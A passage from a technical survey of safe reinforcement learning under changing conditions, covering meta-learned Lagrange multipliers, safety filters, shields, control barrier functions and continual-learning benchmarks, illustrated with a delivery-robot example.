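4. On the training part, it moves the critic's prediction Q(s, a) towards the target r − λ′c + γQ(s′, a′). It also moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
5. On the held-out part, it computes the prediction error δ, which is the target minus the new prediction. The outer loss is δ².
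6. It changes α in the direction that reduces the outer loss.

The rate affects λ′, and λ′ affects both the target and the updated critic. The chain rule then gives

α ← α + 2βδc K₀e^α (J_C − d)(1 − 2η_c g),

where β is the outer learning rate, η_c is the critic's learning rate, and g is the dot product of the critic's gradients before and after its update. If the critic takes small steps, the last factor is positive.

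Whether α rises or falls therefore depends on the sign of δ as well as on the violation. Suppose the delivery robot is over its limit and step 2 raises λ from 10 to 11. A fast trip with a bump is now worth 4 − 11 = −7, but the critic still predicts about −6. So δ is about −1, and α falls, because a lower rate would have kept λ closer to the value that the critic had learned. Early in training, while the agent is still learning to earn more reward, the critic may predict too little. In that case δ is positive and a violation raises α.

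Calian and colleagues also tried the actor's loss as the outer loss, both alone and combined with the critic's. The critic's loss alone worked best, and the actor's alone worked worst. They suggest that D4PG needs an accurate critic to learn a good policy. None of the three outer losses directly measured constraint violation.

### More reward and more violation

The tests used four simulated control tasks, each with three cost limits and four difficulty levels. Every agent trained for 20,000 episodes, and the results are averages over eight random seeds. In the table, overshoot is how much the average cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, or zero if it doesn't.

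| Task | Limits | Return, ordinary | Overshoot, ordinary | Return, MetaL | Overshoot, MetaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.07 to 0.115 | 583 | 0.08 | 853 | 0.20 |
| Humanoid | 0.278 to 0.478 | 295 | 0.47 | 857 | 0.47 |
| Quadruped | 0.545 to 0.745 | 906 | 0.13 | 999 | 0.17 |
| Walker | 0.057 to 0.097 | 810 | 0.00 | 976 | 0.13 |
| All four | | 648 | 0.17 | 921 | 0.24 |

Calian and colleagues scored each agent by its return minus 1,000 times its overshoot. MetaL scored 678 and the ordinary agent 479. The ordinary agent would score higher if the weight on overshoot were above about 3,700, and a hard constraint amounts to an infinite weight.

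MetaL's constraint violations are hardest to justify in the Walker results. It exceeded the limits by 0.13 on average, even though the ordinary agent kept to them almost exactly, which shows they were attainable.

A fixed penalty of 0.1 came close to MetaL, with a return of 907, an overshoot of 0.27 and a score of 641. A penalty of 1 scored slightly higher than MetaL on Walker and Quadruped, but far lower on the other two tasks. So MetaL's main benefit is that nobody has to find the right penalty for each task, though it still needs some tuning because its performance depends on the initial rate. ReLOAD, which uses optimistic updates and no meta-learning, later did at least as well as the earlier methods, including MetaL, in nearly all of the settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried on three of these tasks, and it did better in the hardest settings.

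Calian and colleagues also tested MeSh, in which a network takes the state, action, reward and cost as input and sets a separate penalty for each step. MeSh is more expressive than a single multiplier, but it did worse than MetaL. In the version they favoured, the penalty per unit of cost could not exceed 1, but the robot needs a penalty of 15.

### When the multiplier stops moving

MetaL and the ordinary agent differ most when the agent can't do its task within the limit. In the paper's example, a cart has to swing up a pole at the hardest difficulty level, with a limit of 0.115. The cost stays above the limit, α falls, and the multiplier's learning rate, K₀e^α, drops almost to zero. The multiplier λ therefore settles, and the agent maximises reward with the cost weighted by that λ. An ordinary agent keeps raising λ, which reduces the overshoot but severely lowers the return.

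The change in α is proportional to e^α, so if δ and the excess stay constant, the rate falls roughly as 1/t after t updates. Suppose the robot's floor is so bad that even slow driving exceeds the limit by 0.03 bumps per trip. With K_I fixed at 0.1, λ would rise by 30 over 10,000 trips. If the rate instead fell as 0.1/(1 + 0.01t), λ would rise by only 1.4.

Calian and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they designed MetaL for soft constraints, such as a target for energy use. Violating a soft constraint is undesirable but not catastrophic, and the threshold may be wrong, so it makes sense to settle for a compromise.

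However, a policy can still keep the limit in the case the paper calls "unsolvable". On the cart task, agents with a fixed penalty of 1 had no overshoot at any limit or difficulty level, but they did little of the task, and their return was only 163 out of a possible 1,000. If the constraint is hard, the agent should choose this safe policy despite its low return. MetaL's outer loss doesn't favor the safe policy, because the critic can predict the return of an unsafe one just as accurately.

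A frozen multiplier is also a problem when conditions change. The robot's net excess after a thaw, 9/K_I, is 90 bumps at K_I = 0.1, but 9,000 if K_I has fallen to 0.001 and stays there. K_I may recover, but slowly at first, because changes in α are tiny when e^α is tiny. A lower bound on α would keep the multiplier from freezing.

### What a changing rate does to the guarantees

Bounds on the average violation usually rely on a constant step size for the multiplier λ. For example, *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses a multiplier whose step size stays at β/√K for all K episodes, with bounded costs and some slack in the constraint. With a constant step size, λ tracks the net excess, so if λ stays bounded, so does the net excess.

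A learned rate can break this link. Suppose K_I is 0.1 when the robot is over the limit and 0.4 when it is under. A fast trip then raises λ by 0.015 on average, and a slow trip lowers it by 0.02. The multiplier can hover around 15 indefinitely while the robot drives fast on 57% of its trips and causes 0.114 bumps per trip, more than twice the limit.

One fix is to apply the learned rate to the running total instead of to each new excess, so that λ = K_I × total. If K_I never drops below 0.1, a total above 150 bumps makes λ exceed 15. If the robot responds promptly, it then slows down and the total falls, so a minimum rate is enough to bound the net excess. The drawback is that doubling K_I immediately doubles λ.

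Changes in the rate can also widen the oscillations. In MetaL's form of the update, K_I sets the stiffness of the robot's frictionless spring. If the rate is twice as high on the way back to the limit as on the way out, each swing is 41% wider than the last. The opposite timing makes each swing 29% narrower, so a well-trained rate could damp the oscillation, but MetaL's outer loss doesn't require it to. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a related effect, in which periodic changes in the cost drive the oscillation. In that study, PID control mostly removed the resonance but recovered only a fifth to a quarter of what the plain Lagrangian agent had lost.

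Convergence proofs also require the multiplier to change slowly relative to the policy, which limits how high the learned rate can be. Meta-learning doesn't affect the zero duality gap, which is a property of the task.

### Meta SAC-Lag changes the limit

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) lets the outer loop adjust the limit d itself. The method builds on the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The outer loop also tunes the weight of that bonus. A safety critic, Q_C, estimates the probability of a future failure, giving less weight to distant ones. Each round has four updates.

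1. The multiplier changes in proportion to Q_C − d.
2. The policy improves at the new price λ′.
3. On a fresh batch, the algorithm changes d so as to increase λ′Q_C − Q_R for the new policy, where Q_R is the estimated return.
4. It changes the bonus weight so as to increase the penalised return from typical starting states.

The third update works against the policy, which is trained to keep λ′Q_C − Q_R small. Honari and colleagues intend this opposition to make d reflect the policy's worst-case performance.

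Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derives the gradient. Apart from a positive constant, d changes by

g_C · (λ′g_C − g_R),

where g_R and g_C are the slopes of estimated return and cost with respect to the policy's parameters. Honari interprets this as always pushing the policy towards safety, but the bracket can change sign. For the robot, g_R = 3 and g_C = 0.2, so the limit tightens while λ is below 15 and loosens while it is above.

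The method doesn't keep the learned limit near the one the designer intended. The robot's p rises, and d falls, in proportion to 3 − 0.2λ. Suppose d starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.02 whenever p rises by 0.1. A robot that starts at p = 0.5 can then settle only at p = 0.75 and d = 0.15. One that starts at p = 0.1 can settle only at p = 0.55 and d = 0.11. Both limits are more than twice the original 0.05. Any bound on violation would apply to the learned limit, so the method doesn't suit a limit set by a regulator or a safety engineer.

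Honari and colleagues compared Meta SAC-Lag with the same Lagrangian algorithm using a fixed, hand-tuned limit. An episode ended as soon as the agent violated a constraint, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | Return, fixed limit | Violations, fixed limit | Return, learned limit | Violations, learned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid movement | 956.11 | 42% | 812.90 | 49% |
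| Closing a drawer | 2.19 | 69% | 63.13 | 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 11.65 | 10% | 13.79 | 31% |
| Pushing a box | −6.6 | 66% | 7.49 | 0.4% |
| Turning an egg | 128.66 | 21% | 115.44 | 11% |

The learned limit reduced violations on three tasks and increased them on two. Honari and colleagues call the constraints hard only in the sense that a violation ended the episode. The method still needed some tuning, since the starting value of λ ranged from 10 to 1,000 depending on the task.

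They also trained a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup without spilling or hitting anything. The arm learned the task with a simple reward and performed about as well as versions trained in simulation. Counting spills as violations made the arm move less jerkily but succeed less often. The published results for this task include jerk, acceleration and success rate, but not the number of violations during training.

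### Setting the multiplier directly

Other methods tune λ itself instead of its learning rate. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a meta-gradient to tune the multiplier for an agent that learns from demonstrations. But if a held-out loss determines λ, λ no longer accumulates past violations, so the usual bound on the net excess no longer follows.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the multiplier λ from the current policy's cost c, so it needs neither a meta-gradient nor a learning rate for λ. Minimising λ(d − c) exactly would make λ jump from zero to its maximum as the cost crossed the limit d, so the method adds a quadratic term to smooth the jump. With a term ρλ²/2 alone, the best λ is (c − d)/ρ above the limit and zero below it. This is proportional control with K_P = 1/ρ and no integral term, so it can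 hold λ at 15 only while the robot stays over the limit. The full method also accounts for the variance of the costs.

### Predicting the price from context

An ordinary multiplier adjusts to a thaw only after extra bumps occur. A network that takes the context as input could set λ to 15 as soon as a sensor detected a dry floor, and to 6 on ice.

Researchers have tested state-dependent multipliers, though not mainly for this purpose. *Model-Free Unsupervised Learning for Optimization Problems with Constraints* (2019) uses a network that maps the environment's state to a multiplier. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) does the same for robots, but its constraint limits how far the robot departs from a human's corrections, not how much harm it does.

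Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary update makes a multiplier network for safety constraints oscillate severely. Their method instead trains the network by regression towards target values for the multiplier. They prove that the multipliers converge, and report better safety and return than earlier methods. The network still has to learn the multipliers during training, so it would prevent violations mainly when the robot met a familiar floor again.

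*EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier worked in practice because it grew large enough to enforce the constraint, even though the paper's theory requires one that varies with the state and action. A single λ above 15 would also keep the robot safe on both floors, but only by making it drive slowly all the time.

A predicted price is fragile on its own, because a prediction of 14.9 instead of 15 is enough to make the robot drive fast on every dry trip. A sturdier design, which is only a proposal, adds the usual integral term to the prediction:

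λ = g(context) + K_I × (running total of the excess).

The integral term now corrects only the prediction's errors. If the network predicts 6 on ice and 13 on a dry floor, a thaw causes a net excess of 2/K_I bumps, or 20 at K_I = 0.1, compared with 90 without the prediction.

The bound on the net excess holds even if the network's predictions are useless, as long as they are never negative. Once the integral term reaches 15, λ is at least 15 whatever the network predicts. At that point, a robot that responds promptly slows down and the integral term stops growing, so the net excess, starting from zero, is never much more than 150 bumps, however often the floor changes.

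Single trips can still go wrong. If the network mistakes ice for a dry floor, the multiplier is too high and the robot is merely slow, but if it mistakes a dry floor for ice, the multiplier is too low and the robot drives fast every time. Tomashevskiy and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) also use forecasts of the context, but to construct the constraints rather than to set a multiplier.

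### Learned gains and learned steps with a fallback

Learned PID gains are already used outside safe reinforcement learning. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) trains an agent with PPO to adjust a controller's gains, and tests it in simulation and in drone flights. No published work seems to test learned gains on a Lagrange multiplier. The ADRC method of Zhang and colleagues comes closest because it adjusts the observer's speed during training, but it uses a hand-written formula.

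A designer could let a network choose K_P and K_D and leave K_I fixed. If costs are bounded and the gains are capped, the learned terms can lower λ by at most G. The integral term then stops growing at about 15 + G, so the net excess is at most about (15 + G)/K_I. For K_I = 0.1, this bound is 200 bumps when G = 5, compared with 150 when G = 0. The network could choose when to apply damping without losing the bound, but convergence of the current policy would need a separate proof.

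Safeguarded learned optimisation would give the network more freedom. The network outputs a new λ, which the algorithm uses only if it passes a check. Otherwise, the algorithm uses an ordinary update that runs in the background. Applying this method to the robot's multiplier is also only a proposal.

Choosing the check is the hard part. An ordinary optimisation algorithm can test whether a proposed step reduces the error, but the robot would need about 1,900 trips to tell an average of 0.06 bumps from 0.05 with reasonable confidence, and the floor might change in the meantime. A simpler check accepts any proposed λ that is at most G below the ordinary one, which gives the same bound of (15 + G)/K_I. With G = 0, the network can only make the robot more cautious, so its mistakes can reduce reward but don't weaken the bound.

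The fallback is only as safe as the ordinary update. If the network's proposals keep failing the check after a thaw, the robot exceeds the limit by as much as it would without the network.

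## How can a limit be enforced at every step while conditions change?

A safety filter can enforce a limit at every step by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any that would break the limit. The filter has to predict what each action will do, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. When conditions change, the filter must either be updated quickly or have a margin wide enough to cover the change. The filter also needs at least one safe action to choose from.

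So far the delivery robot has chosen one speed for a whole trip, so a ban on bumps forced it to drive slowly throughout. With a filter, it can drive fast down an empty corridor and brake when someone steps out.

### The closest safe action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer after the policy. The layer uses a measurable safety signal c̄(s), such as a temperature or a position, that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network maps the state s to a vector g(s), which gives the effect of each part of the action on the signal. The predicted signal after action a is c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

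If the policy proposes the action μ, the layer looks for the action a that

minimises ½‖a − μ‖², subject to c̄ + gᵀa ≤ C.

If μ meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest safe action lies exactly on the limit. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a − μ + λg = 0, or a = μ − λg. Substituting this into c̄ + gᵀa = C gives λ, and a floor at zero covers both cases:

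λ = max(0, (c̄ + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg).

This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recomputes it for every action, so it doesn't have to build up through past violations.

Suppose the robot must not pass the 9.5-metre mark in a loading bay. It is at 9.2 metres, its action consists of a forward and a sideways speed, and g = (0.4, 0.3). The policy proposes μ = (1.0, 0.5), which would move the robot 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 metres, to 9.75. That is 0.25 metres too far. Dividing this excess by gᵀg, which is also 0.25, gives λ = 1. The layer therefore subtracts g from the proposed action to get (0.6, 0.2), which moves the robot 0.30 metres, to the 9.5-metre mark.

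Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which an agent steered a ball or a spaceship inside a closed region. They first trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, the agent violated no constraints in ten runs per task, whereas agents trained with penalties in the reward still committed many violations. These results exclude the pretraining episodes, in which random actions could carry the object over the boundary.

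The method assumes that the agent can correct a dangerous situation within one or a few steps, and that at most one constraint matters at a time. To allow for inertia, the researchers made the layer intervene some distance before the real boundary. The model g must also stay accurate. If the robot slides 50% farther on ice, the corrected action moves it 0.45 metres, to 9.65 instead of the predicted 9.5.

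The model can keep learning while the agent trains. Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from this, but their environments didn't change. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of safe learning methods for simulated driving, trains the model alongside the policy because the data the policy generates differ from the data collected beforehand. Low prediction error alone doesn't show that the model is safe to use. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each pretraining episode, the model predicted better but the safety layer worked worse. They conclude that the data must cover varied behaviour.

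### Planning several steps ahead

A one-step correction can come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The paper's filter, called a shield, accounts for the need to act early. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states.

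An algorithm then treats safety as a game between the agent and an environment that may make any move the model allows. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then keeps marking states from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield forbids actions that could lead to a marked state. It can give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards.

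Suppose the robot moves two cells per step at full speed and one at low speed, and can change speed by only one level per step. After a step at full speed, it needs a step at low speed before it can stop, so the shield allows full speed only when at least three cells ahead are free. On ice, each reduction in speed takes effect one step late. The robot then covers 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 cells before it stops, so a shield built for a dry floor lets it drive into a wall four cells away.

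The guarantee holds during and after training, however slowly the agent learns. It requires a model that covers everything that can happen in the real environment. The model can be coarse. It can also cover both floor conditions, but the robot then needs five free cells even when the floor is dry.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly when the state x is safe. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some control input u satisfies

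ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, show that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if the controller always satisfies this condition. Their controller solves a small optimisation problem in real time to combine the condition with a performance goal. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists applications to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

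If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, h is the distance minus 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed u, h falls at rate u. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h, so the filter allows up to 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres and up to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. The robot slows as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.5 metres.

This requires a correct model of how the input changes the state. If the robot slides towards the person at an extra 0.1 metres per second, h can fall to −0.1, which leaves the robot 0.4 metres away. At that distance, the filter's command to back away cancels the slide. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. A designer who knows the largest possible disturbance could set the filter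 to 0.6 metres to keep the real limit of 0.5.

### Carrying the budget in the state

A limit on the total cost of an episode requires the agent to keep track of its remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy this budget as an extra input, so that it can learn to be more careful as the budget runs out. The guarantee that the limit holds with probability 1 relies on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but in practice the method uses a finite one. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but some went over again at values of 10,000 and above, probably because of numerical problems.

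A few test episodes in Safety Gym exceeded the budget, while all those on a simpler pendulum task stayed within it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent violations during training. The guarantee holds only if training finds the best policy for the conditions in which the agent will work.

The method handles a change in the limit well. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked with budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining, so a new house rule would only change the starting value of the budget z. A frozen floor is harder to handle because the policy learned on a dry floor how much risk it could take with a given budget, even though z still tracks the bumps correctly.

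*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the budget to decide which policy acts. The learned policy's action goes ahead only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if a known cautious policy, the prior, takes over after this action. Otherwise the prior acts. Suppose the robot may cause three scratches per shift and has caused one. Ignoring discounting, it may take a shortcut if Q is 1.5, because 2.5 is below 3, but not if Q is 2.2. The proof covers every training episode with probability 1 − δ, provided that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Q is an expected cost, though, so a single episode can still turn out worse.

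### How wide the margin must be

All these guarantees rely on knowledge that the agent has before it starts to explore. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe exploration is ill-posed without such knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe if the dynamics could be anything. The method starts with an approximate model, a bound on its error and the assumption that at least one policy is safe for every model within that bound. It then samples many plausible models and requires the policy to keep its expected cost within the limit on all of them.

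As data accumulate, the sampled models agree more closely and the agent can be less cautious. Vignola and colleagues can rely on this because they assume fixed dynamics. In a changing environment, old data become less reliable, so the uncertainty should grow again between measurements.

The required margin follows from a simple bound. Let ĉ be the predicted safety signal after an action, e the largest prediction error at the last update, and ν the most that the true value can change per day. After k days the true value is at most ĉ + e + νk, so the filter should approve an action only if

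ĉ + e + νk ≤ C.

The robot's brakes illustrate how this limits performance. A robot driving at v metres per second and braking at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so with 1 metre of free space its top safe speed is √(2b) metres per second. Suppose an exact brake test measures b = 2, and wear can lower b by at most 0.1 per day.

| Days since the brake test | Lowest possible braking rate (m/s²) | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
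|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

After 15 days without a test, the robot has to drive at half its original speed even if the brakes haven't worn at all. A new test can restore the lost speed, and the robot can do one without an accident by braking hard in an empty corridor. This is an advantage over a Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts only after costs occur.

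However, the bound ν must be correct. If a freeze can lower b from 2 to 0.5 overnight, a filter that accounts only for wear will still permit a speed of 2 metres per second the next morning, when the robot would need 4 metres to stop instead of 1. To be safe against a freeze at any time, the filter would have to assume b = 0.5 every day.

### When no safe action is left

If the floor freezes while the robot is driving at 2 metres per second, 1 metre from an obstacle, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1.73 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can. A filter that detects the ice immediately can choose the least harmful action, but it can't enforce the limit.

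The robot must avoid such situations before the change happens. When building a shield, the designer can treat a freeze as a move that the environment may make at any time. The robot then always keeps enough distance to stop on ice, so with 1 metre of free space it travels at no more than 1 metre per second. With a reliable forecast, it would need to slow down only when a freeze is possible.

Many guarantees assume that a safe fallback exists. Stopping is often safe for a delivery robot, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

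### Filters that follow changing conditions

Three 2026 preprints describe filters that tighten or loosen their limits as conditions change. Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University wrote all three and tested the filters in the same driving simulator, highway-env, so the results don't independently confirm one another.

The simplest design, from May, is called CPSS. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining cost budget by the number of remaining steps. With a total budget B, a cost so far of Cₜ and T steps in the episode, the limit for the next step is

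τₜ = g (B − Cₜ)/(T − t),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the budget is 3 for 100 steps, the first limit is 0.03 at g = 1. If 2.5 of it is gone halfway through, the limit drops to 0.5/50 = 0.01. The filter replaces any action whose estimated cost is above the limit.

The preprint proves that the total cost stays within the budget B if the step limits add up to no more than B. That condition often fails, because unspent budget raises later limits. In a 100-step episode with no costs and g = 1, the limits add up to about 5.2 times B. The total cost still can't exceed B, because no step can use more than the remaining budget. This guarantee holds only if the cost estimates are right and a fallback action within the limit exists.

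Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on merging, motorway driving, intersection crossing and racetrack driving, each with four levels of change in the traffic. Adding the filter to an agent trained with DQN reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The result is less clear for merging at the highest level of change, where the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. Oddly, the agent without a filter collided more often when the traffic didn't change, in 10% of cases. The experiments used few random seeds and had no fixed filter for comparison, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the limit. The preprint doesn't report reward either.

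LILAC+, the design in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, also from May, adds forecasts. It predicts traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, and uses the forecast to set limits such as the minimum gap to the car in front. It also compares how fast conditions will change with how fast the agent has recently managed to adapt. If the ratio ρ of these speeds is above 1, the filter becomes stricter. Its limit for the next step is

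τ = (remaining budget / remaining steps) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With R = 0, β = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the limit falls to two thirds of its normal value.

The main test used only the merging task, under strong changes, with 30 runs from 10 random seeds.

| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
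| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adapting the constraints removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by a further 8%. These results probably overstate how well LILAC+ would work in a real car, because it read the current conditions directly from the simulator, and a real car would have to infer them from noisy sensors. According to the preprint, strict enforcement can fail if a change is abrupt and unlike any the predictor has learned from, or if no safe fallback exists.

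The September preprint presents FC-Goal, which infers the conditions from the agent's own experience. In it, Tomashevskiy combines forecasting with calibrated uncertainty as follows.

1. A neural network summarises the first steps of an episode as a short vector, the context.
2. A second network predicts the contexts of at least the next ten episodes. Meta-learning trains it to adjust quickly when the pattern of changes shifts.
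3. Conformal calibration, which uses the sizes of past forecast errors, sets a region around each forecast that should contain the true context with probability 1 − α.
4. A third network predicts a cautious value for the clearance to other vehicles at each future step. The true clearance should be lower only with probability q.
5. The filter simulates many action sequences and accepts only those that keep enough clearance for every context it samples from the region. If none passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

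If the calibration is right and the filter finds an acceptable sequence, the car keeps its clearance for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. With α = 0.01, q = 0.001 and n = 10, this is 98%. But the risk adds up over time. For 1,000 steps, the preprint's bound on the probability of a violation is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To reduce the bound to 1%, α + nq would have to be 0.0001. Conformal calibration also assumes that future errors resemble past ones. A sliding window of recent errors helps with slow drift, but a sudden new condition can still fall outside the region.

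The table compares versions of the filter on the merging task when conditions changed after 30% of episodes, with results averaged over agents trained with DQN and PPO.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

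Adapting to the current context reduced collisions by more than half compared with the fixed constraint. Forecasting alone prevented few additional collisions, while calibration reduced those that remained by about 90%. Planning for a range of possible contexts therefore seems to matter more than predicting the most likely one.

FC-Goal also reduced collisions by 87% to 97% on four road layouts. But the figures for the motorway layout match the averages for the merging task elsewhere in the preprint, so the labels may be wrong. The experiments used three random seeds, and the full method still had some collisions.

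### Combining a filter with a learning policy

A filter complements a learned policy by blocking individual unsafe actions, including those soon after conditions change, while the policy learns to earn reward without constant correction. But the filter also keeps the policy from experiencing the violations it would learn from. Dalal and colleagues point out that an agent trained with penalties has to violate a constraint often enough to learn to avoid it.

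If a filter prevents every bump on the dry floor, the recorded cost is always zero. The Lagrange multiplier λ starts at 15 and, at K_I = 0.1, falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per trip, reaching zero after 3,000 trips. As soon as λ drops below 15, the best response is to drive fast on every trip.

If the floor then freezes and the outdated filter fails to detect the danger, the robot causes 0.5 bumps per trip, ten times the limit. λ starts at zero because the filter had been preventing bumps, and by the time λ reaches 6, the right value on ice, the robot has caused 60 more bumps than the limit allows. Without the filter, λ would have been about 15 when the floor froze, and the robot would have slowed down almost immediately.

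One remedy is to count each intervention as a cost. If the filter intervenes on 20% of fast trips, exactly the ones that would have ended in a bump, λ settles at 15 as before. But if it has a wide margin and intervenes on 50% of fast trips, λ settles at 3/0.5 = 6, and the robot drives fast on only 10% of its trips, as if the floor were icy. The policy then adapts to the filter's margin instead of the actual risk of a bump. LILAC+ similarly penalises the policy for breaking the adaptive constraints, so the penalty doesn't depend on collisions.

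Overriding the policy's actions also complicates the training data. Suppose the policy proposes full speed towards a person and the filter brakes instead. If the algorithm records the harmless outcome under "full speed", the agent learns that full speed is safe. Recording it under "brake" is correct, but then the agent learns nothing about full speed. A designer could add a penalty for the rejected proposal, based on the filter's prediction.

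A policy doesn't always come to rely on its filter, though. In a video of one spaceship task, Dalal and colleagues show an agent that gradually learned the evasive manoeuvres itself and needed fewer corrections. That task didn't change during training, so the filter's corrections remained a good guide.

The filter can also remove the evidence a meta-learned policy needs to recognise a change. The robot inferred the type of floor from its bumps, so if the filter prevents bumps, the robot must rely on other signals, such as wheel slip or braking distance. Similarly, if the outer loop scores only the reward earned with the filter switched on, it may favour an update rule that proposes unsafe actions, since the filter blocks them with little loss of reward. Scoring the proposed actions as well as the executed ones would discourage this.

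A learned forecast can also adjust the filter itself, but then a forecast error can weaken the guarantee. A cautious design would let the forecast tighten the filter immediately but require a measurement before loosening it. The robot would slow down as soon as its forecast predicted ice, and speed up again only after a brake test showed that the floor was dry.

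## How have the methods performed in tests with changing conditions?

In tests with changing conditions, agents trained with Lagrangian methods cause far less harm than agents that ignore safety, but they still cause some. In the most detailed comparison, a fixed penalty combined with protection against forgetting often did better than an adjustable penalty. Few tests include both Lagrangian and meta-learned agents, and none shows clearly which handles change better.

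### Three robots whose circumstances change

Coursey and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, ran eight algorithms on three simulated benchmarks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above 3.21 metres per second. Its condition changes every million steps, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Ant, a four-legged robot, follows the same sequence but loses both front or both back legs, and its speed limit is 2.62 metres per second.

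In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step until the episode ends or the arm picks it up.

The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds. They measured the final reward on each task (for the arm, the success rate during training) and the total cost per visit to a task. Their forgetting score is the reward lost between the end of one visit and the start of the next, divided by the reward gained through learning. An agent that starts at 0, reaches 2,000 and later resumes the task at 1,500 scores 0.25. A negative score means that the agent earned more reward when it resumed the task than when it left it.

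### A fixed penalty with a memory

One of the eight algorithms, Safe EWC, adds two things to PPO. It replaces the reward r with r − 5c, which amounts to a Lagrange multiplier fixed at 5. It also uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy for catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. After each task, the algorithm stores the network's weights θ* and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each weight from how strongly it affects the probabilities of the agent's actions. On later tasks it adds

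(κ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the loss, where κ sets the strength of the protection. An unimportant weight can change freely, while an important one stays close to its old value.

The penalty of 5 comes from a pilot study in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025). It is the highest reward of PPO with EWC divided by its highest cost. The penalty is large for a running robot, because an extra metre per second earns a reward of only about 1 per step. HalfCheetah therefore gains from breaking the speed limit only if it can run faster than about 8.2 metres per second.

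### The results

The table gives averages over seeds and tasks, with the standard deviation of the cost.

| Benchmark | Method | Reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
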